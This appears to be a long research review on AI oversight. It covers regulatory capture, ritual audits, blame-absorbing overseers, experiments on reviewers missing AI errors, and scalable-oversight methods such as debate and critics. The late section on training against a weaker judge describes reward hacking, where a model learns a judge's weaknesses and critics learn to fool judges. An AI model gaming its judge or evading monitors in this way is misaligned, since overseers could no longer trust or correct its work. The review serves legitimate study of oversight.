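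The evidence for regulatory capture is weaker than its reputation suggests. Dal Bó called the empirical evidence scarce, and Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true several years later. They describe a supposedly classic case from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum. Critics had seen the refusal as a favour to existing broadcasters, but every major interest group supported it, including listeners. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, looks like a much clearer case, since its staff took bribes and excessive gifts from the industry. But Carrigan (2014) observes in *Captured by Disaster* that most commentators asked why the agency was captured, and few asked how far it was captured or how much this contributed to the spill. Voters and legislators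 had also pushed the agency towards the industry.

A regulator's past career in industry doesn't prove much about how lenient they will be, either. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior US federal regulators and found that those who had moved between the public and private sectors enforced rules more strictly. A former AI company employee may similarly know where to look for violations.

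Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a testing rule prevents £100 million of harm a year and costs £40 million to run. If lobbying removes £30 million of the benefit, the rule's benefits still exceed its costs by £30 million. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. If lobbying removes £70 million, the costs exceed the benefits by £10 million, which is strong capture. They argue that only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule, and suspect that strong capture is rare.

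### Rules for show

A check can also become ineffective inside the organisation that adopts it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. An AI company without an ethics board, for example, may look irresponsible to investors and legislators, so it creates one. The board's demands then conflict with the release schedule. The company can't easily abolish the board or miss the schedule, so the board meets every month and the engineers work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from daily work decoupling. It lasts because people inside the organisation assume good faith and avoid close inspection, which would expose it.

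A board that has never delayed or changed a release would be a sign of decoupling, but not conclusive evidence, because teams may drop bad proposals when they know the board will see them. Early drafts would show whether teams do this.

In other cases the organisation follows its own rules faithfully, but the rules don't work. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to this kind of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). One example is the benefits clerk who spends exactly the ninety seconds her manual prescribes on each claim. She already follows the manual, so enforcing it more strictly would achieve nothing.

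Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that outside audits can become rituals and fail to catch problems. Auditors usually can't observe the quality of work directly, so they examine records and control procedures. The organisation learns to produce good records, the auditor confirms that they are in order, and everyone feels reassured. When something goes wrong, people usually demand more auditing.

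An AI company may be tempted in the same way to report that experts spent 1,000 hours trying to make its model misbehave, without saying how little access they had. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weighting such hours by the testers' independence and access. With illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester count as 1,000 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if the tester can only send it questions through an ordinary interface. Mehta expects companies to game these measures, just as banks chose favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks. International banking rules now limit the benefit by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5 per cent of the one a standard method gives.

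An audit is probably a ritual if no finding could have changed a decision. Even an audit of paperwork, though, can expose careless fraud and leave evidence for a later court case. Power discusses how audits go wrong but doesn't estimate how many do.

American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers considerable room to decide what counted as compliance. Employers responded with written policies, special offices and grievance procedures. These became standard, and judges, who can't see an employer's motives, began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called such measures symbolic structures, because an employer can have all of them and still discriminate. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to these structures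 more over time.

"Human oversight" is equally open to interpretation. An AI case would show symbolic compliance if a court or regulator accepted an oversight committee as proof of oversight without asking what the committee had changed. However, the growing deference in the court data doesn't show that judges reached the wrong result, since some grievance procedures do protect employees.

### The person who takes the blame

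Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb blame and so protect a technical system and those responsible for it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Automation takes over most of the control, but formal responsibility stays with the operator. After an accident, attention turns to the last person who might have prevented it. In one of Elish's cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame.

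This gives an organisation a reason to appoint an overseer who has no power. Suppose a company's AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident each year. An accident costs the company £10 million if the public and the courts blame the company, but only £1 million if they blame an employee. A powerless overseer costs £50,000 a year and prevents nothing. Real oversight costs £300,000 and halves the number of accidents. The company's expected yearly costs are then:

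| | Blame moves to the overseer | Blame stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Powerless overseer | £150,000 | £1,050,000 |
| Real oversight | £350,000 | £800,000 |

With these invented figures, the company's cheapest choice depends on who pays after an accident. A powerless overseer is cheapest if blame shifts away from the company. If blame stays with the company, real oversight is cheapest and a powerless overseer is the most expensive option.

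The law often makes employers pay for their employees' negligence, which weakens the incentive to shift blame onto an individual. Doing so may still help a company escape criminal charges or bad publicity. Elish also leaves open whether anyone intends the arrangement, and a badly designed control room can have the same result as a deliberate plan. To detect the arrangement in an AI company, one would compare the overseer's job description with her actual powers and look at whom the company disciplined after earlier failures. If she is responsible for every output but needs a manager's permission to stop the system, she is likely to take the blame for decisions she couldn't control.

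### Competition as a reason to drop checks

Governments and companies sometimes remove checks openly, arguing that a rival will win if they don't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In a submission to the US government that year, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to stay ahead of China.

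Companies can make the same argument about each other, since a developer that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful one. Mehta notes that in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, and replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports.

Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that a technological lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation considerably, but Abiri cites research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that faster development makes a country safer, but the same haste can spread tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons and produce systems that nobody can control.

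The argument against the third assumption seems the strongest, because building an unsafe system first doesn't protect a country from it. The other two arguments are weaker. A government may see a shrinking gap as a reason to hurry, and a short lead could become more valuable if AI systems help to build their successors. Environmental rules are also an imperfect guide to how much AI testing would delay a release.

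Abiri's position also mixes two diagnoses that call for different remedies. If a country gains no advantage from dropping checks, even when it does so alone, governments are making a mistake that each could correct without waiting for the others. If a country does gain an advantage, but every country is worse off when all of them drop checks, each government has reason to continue until the others agree to stop. The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests the second diagnosis, while much of Abiri's evidence supports the first. He adds that the argument for dropping checks persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

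Competition can be real and still be used as an excuse for weak checks, so showing that a rival exists does little to explain why a check is weak. The time the check takes is more informative. If a company cites competition when it stops publishing test results that it still produces, competition is a poor explanation, because publishing them would hardly have slowed it down.

### The case against a central regulator

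Ball argues that a strong public regulator, the obvious remedy if companies have reasons to weaken their own checks, would have harmful incentives of its own. He is concerned about influence from AI companies, but also from lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others whose income advanced AI threatens. A single regulator with broad powers would give all these groups one place to lobby for rules that protect their work. For example, they could seek a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's output, which would make human review compulsory for reasons unrelated to safety.

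Ball also doubts that governments would equip the regulator properly. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties often supported its work, but it lacked adequate funding and relied on outdated computer systems. An agency can evidently be short of money even when few politicians oppose its purpose, so this kind of weakness doesn't require the sabotage that Moe's theory describes.

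Mehta, who favours a central coordinator, warns of a more serious danger, that the state might abuse the powers. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Even a voluntary scheme run by well-meaning officials would create a reporting system that a hostile government could later take over. Mehta proposes protections including legal limits on how officials use the data, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

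Dickinson would go further and rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and laws against fraud. He argues that legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that their rules soon become outdated. Courts avoid some of this guesswork because they usually judge harms that have already happened, but this is also a weakness because they can't reverse a catastrophe.

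Ball's own proposal keeps some advance checking but has several private bodies, licensed by the government, certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. This arrangement might attract more expertise and money than a public agency could. But certifiers that compete for developers have a reason to be lenient, which could encourage the ritual audits that Power described. Ball foresees this risk and includes safeguards against it. A government agency faces less pressure to be lenient, because the companies it regulates can't switch to another agency without moving to another jurisdiction.

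## Experiments on people who oversee AI

Experiments can test whether reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes when their organisation sincerely wants them to and gives them the file, the authority and enough time. They can answer this better than an organisation's own records, because the researchers decide which advice is wrong and can count how often people accept it.

### Why people accept wrong advice

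A benefits clerk makes an error of commission when she signs a wrongful refusal because the system recommended it, and an error of omission when she pays a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) attributes both to automation bias. Anchoring, a related effect, pulls a person's judgement towards the first answer she sees. She may still study the case closely, but she tends to look for signs that the answer is right.

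An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, shows how strong these effects can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

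| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap somewhat overstates the harm, since correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. Even so, the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

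Oversight is even harder when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer spots 90 per cent of its mistakes but also objects to 5 per cent of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, she will object rightly 9 times and wrongly about 500 times. If she learns the results, she will see that she is nearly always wrong when she disagrees with the system, and she may reasonably stop disagreeing.

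People can become worse overseers when the system they oversee is more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers an economic explanation, which is that people gain less from making an effort when the AI is better.

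### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether physicians notice when an AI tool begins to fail. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand. The AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something had broken.

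Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten, where every AI recommendation was wrong. They therefore did far better than the AI would have done alone, but not much better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. The researchers expected this to help, because it makes people examine the evidence before the AI's answer can anchor them. It made no difference overall, but in the last ten cases the group that answered first got 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer straight away. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they had given up correct answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI.

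This is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI really is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in 86 per cent of cases, so she should usually defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent, she is right in 80 per cent of disagreements and should usually keep her own answer. But she can observe only that they now disagree in about five cases out of ten instead of two, which might mean that the AI is failing or that she is. The participants' ratings suggest that many thought they themselves were failing, since their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

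All participants in the study saw the four sets of cases in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the final gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Still, the gap suggests that judging first is not a dependable remedy, although *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which the technique reduced over-reliance.

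Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within a few seconds. All participants gave an answer first, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences. These rates are low partly because only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one, and the public had scored just 52 per cent during practice. No group saw the advice before answering, so the experiment cannot show that judging first protected anyone.

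Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This is hard to accept as stated, because only half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The figure probably includes cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

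Overseers sometimes have to stop advice that is reasonably accurate but unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on this task. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

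1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third chose alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both, and which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

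The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

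The biased advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who chose without AI favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

People can mostly ignore a system and still reproduce its bias. Suppose 100 managers each hire one person and, left alone, would choose 52 women and 48 men. If the AI changes only five managers' minds, each time in favour of a man, the result is 47 women and 53 men. An overseer in that position could truthfully say that she uses her own judgement, and a check of individual decisions would probably find nothing wrong. The managers' own prejudices also remain. In the experiment, personal preferences influenced choices as much with an AI as without one.

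The pay scheme may explain why the warning had so little effect. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were about 92 per cent accurate and the fair ones about 85 per cent, so a professional who resisted the generic models' bias could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving professionals this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

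In an earlier study, from 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen examined how people made pretrial decisions with the help of an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions this widened the racial disparity in their decisions. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. It is unclear why explanations worked there when a warning failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but one difference is that parole decisions do not offer the same reward for following a biased prediction.

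### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

Expecting a person and an AI together to do better than the AI alone is a demanding standard. If the person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent, the AI has helped the person a great deal, but the pair still does worse than the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for oversight: the pair should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first standard while the AI was working well, scoring 81 per cent when it scored 90. Once the AI began to fail, they did better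 than it did but missed the second standard, because they did worse than unaided people. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a few routine decisions may be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's AI models, and newer trials give mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either the model alone or unaided students. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem to automation bias. Their AI correctly identified all 100 severe cases of a narrowed heart valve, but the five cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with it than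 without it.

### When oversight helped

People are much better at catching visible errors than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own. Each person worked through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in two, and was wrong but still passed the checks in the other two. The instructions had described the checks as covering only basic functions. Participants readily identified the visible failures but corrected only 28 of 71 silent ones. In 79 per cent of the cases they failed to correct, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

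In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but often not the kind that could reveal the mistake. One program kept a running total of a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the mistake in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

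A useful check also needs information that does not come from the system being checked. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, but the agent may repeat the same misunderstanding when it does so. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists had independent information, such as scan reports. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5 per cent of a language model's responses, a figure that includes only the hallucinations somebody noticed. In one response, the model described a feature of the heart that the scan report did not mention, which a cardiologist could see by reading the report. Cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall.

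People defer to AI more when its answers are hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This may be why AI explanations have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch, but can increase it otherwise.

Feedback on past decisions looks more promising. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions, while feedback improved both. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection and found that explanations were associated with better joint human–AI performance when people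 also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse performance when they did not. This analysis compared different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result.

The coding experiment also gives some support. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had fared. The share of silent mistakes that participants corrected rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice may have contributed. Their confidence hardly changed.

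Seeing an AI fail once seems to make people more careful only briefly. Participants who had just seen a visible failure corrected 12 of 24 silent mistakes in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, an employer who plants errors to keep reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

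Time also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected a silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better evidence that effort matters, from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but not for every approval, also makes correcting the AI more work than agreeing with it.

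Expertise in the task helps people catch mistakes. In the coding experiment, beginners in the programming language Python corrected 17 per cent of silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Giving AI to novices is tempting because they have the most to gain from it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior doctors benefit most from correct advice and are also the most vulnerable to wrong advice.

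Training people to be sceptical of AI does not guarantee that they will catch its errors. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received accurate suggestions from ChatGPT on six cases, and half received suggestions with errors in three of the six. The physicians still anchored on confident mistakes. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, it cannot show whether the training helped. The West Point comparison includes people without the cadets' training, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later, so training is only one possible reason for their better results.

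### Who feels responsible

Since people often miss errors, a designer might limit what they can do wrong. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the final round, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

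Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others did, and felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. But they did not hold the developer any more responsible. On the account by Sterz and colleagues, they were largely right to feel less responsible, because a person without real alternatives has little causal power.

Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues see this as good news for designers, who can remove bad options without making the overseer feel like a bystander. But they also warn that a company could make the overseer an ideal moral crumple zone by offering her one sensible action and one absurd one. She might still accept the blame for a result she could hardly influence.

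The safety results suggest that accurate decisions are hard to combine with human responsibility. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not measurably improve decisions. Offering only one option did, but it left the person able only to accept or refuse. Across all groups, participants refused in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Refusing could not save the drone, so this rate is weak evidence of how often people would use a veto that worked.

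### From the laboratory to the workplace

When researchers randomly assign people to see correct or incorrect advice, a difference in their answers is very likely due to the advice. These experiments don't measure how often the same thing happens in a hospital or benefits office.

The most important difference between these experiments and real oversight is how often the AI is wrong. If Schlicker and colleagues had used an AI that fails once in 1,000 cases, their 48 participants would together have seen about two errors in 1,920 classifications, too few to study. Researchers therefore plant many more, such as the 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 in the mammography experiment. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, and some do. One person in the coding experiment began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after seeing the first results. Such suspicion probably makes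 human oversight look better in the laboratory than it is. Real reviewers also get tired, work under time pressure and may lose skills over years of relying on a machine, and an hour's session captures none of these effects.

Other differences between experiments and real work can make human oversight look worse than it is. A participant listening to a recording cannot examine the patient, look up earlier tests or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Participants' mistakes also harm nobody. Another programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would get more checking. People may overestimate how careful they would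 be, but a physician whose patient could die has more reason to check.

Experiments on real decisions avoid many of these problems. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how an algorithm's recommendations affected judges' decisions about releasing people before trial. Many employers would not allow a similar experiment. Aylin Caliskan, who helped to run a laboratory study of biased hiring advice at the University of Washington, told HCAMag that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive. A hospital also cannot ethically put false findings in patients' files to see who notices unless someone is ready to remove them before they affect treatment.

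## Experiments on overseeing AI that is more capable than the overseer

The programmers who missed silent mistakes could have caught them with a better test. Someone whose AI system writes a proof she can't follow, or more code than she could read in a year, may have no such test. She has to rely on the system's own explanation, on a critic that looks for flaws in the work, or on another AI system's verdict. Researchers call methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers scalable oversight. Watching the system at work is not an easy alternative, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

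Researchers can't tell whether an overseer judged an answer correctly unless they know the right answer themselves. They therefore choose questions whose answers they know and give them to a judge who doesn't, usually a layperson or a weaker AI model. They count an oversight method as successful if it makes this judge more accurate. The results may not carry over to a much larger gap in ability, since two of today's models resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

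### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI model defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's answers over several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do then picks the winner, which the developer would reward in training. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, because the honest side has to find only one false claim that the judge can check.

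*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes uneven early results. In the 2018 experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help human judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help, but mostly when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

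Debate is usually compared with a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with such an adviser. This is a poor position for judging claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single copy, which defended the true or the false answer at random, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of the 140 sessions in which they began with it and the adviser argued against it.

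Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. A single adviser made no significant difference. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3 per cent.

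These comparisons make debate look somewhat better than it is, because an adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is worse than most real assistants, which usually argue for the answer they produced themselves. Debate also doesn't protect judges from persuasive presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone moved 369 human judges an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

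AI judges are cheaper than people, but debate helps them less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which may have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Replacing the debate with a single adviser is no safer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the adviser 72 per cent of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

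*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a form of debate in which the models work together, rather than compete, to reduce a complicated dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can check.

### What a single critic adds

AI-written critiques are simpler than a debate. One model answers a question, another looks for flaws in the answer, and the judge checks the reported flaws. If the answer is a computer program, the critic might name an input for which the program gives a wrong result. The judge then has to check only that input instead of searching thousands of inputs for one that fails.

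Elasky and colleagues trace the idea to studies from 2022 and 2024, in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. Some critiques also described flaws that did not exist. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles. Here the comparison was fairer, because the model always argued for its own answer. They scored judges by averaging how well they recognised right answers and how well they recognised wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

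The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique, as human reviewers may do when someone else has already checked. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

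AI critics can still overlook a whole class of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The experiment did not count false alarms, so it doesn't show how much time a person would waste on mistaken objections.

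### Training against a weaker judge

In the experiments described so far, the models argued in front of a judge but did not learn from the verdict. Training is a harder test because if a developer rewards a model whenever a judge accepts its answer, the model will gradually find the judge's weaknesses. This problem is called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy, after an early improvement, declined. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set was:

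| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by using a fallible judge, or about 45 per cent. That gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This is more useful because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

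The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs it won on almost every problem, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. They think a critic will fool the judge unless the rules restrain it, but short critiques leave less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, a round of rebuttal made up for part of the loss. They warn that the method may work less well on questions of value or open-ended research, where there is no definite answer to check the arguments against.

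### Chains of weaker and stronger systems

A person could also supervise a slightly more capable AI system, use it to supervise a stronger one, and continue upwards. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the AI wins, and give each side an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the AI's is H, the overseer wins with probability

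p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the overseer and the AI have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the AI's rating is 400 points higher, that chance is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight game, not general ability. In the model, small improvements in general ability don't raise the skill of a system too weak to understand the game. Once a system is past that point, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as the game allows. The line can be steeper for the overseer or for the AI, and the one with the steeper line gains more skill as both improve.

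Every link in a chain has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. More links make each step smaller and safer, but also give the chain more places to break. Suppose the target is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability, that both sides gain one point of skill for each point of ability, and that the overseer would be 400 points ahead if the two were equally able. The formula then gives:

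| Number of steps | Chance that each step holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 81% | 43% |
| 6 | 85% | 37% |

Using three steps works best here, but it still fails more often than it succeeds. If the AI has the advantage when it and its overseer are equally capable, extra steps generally don't help.

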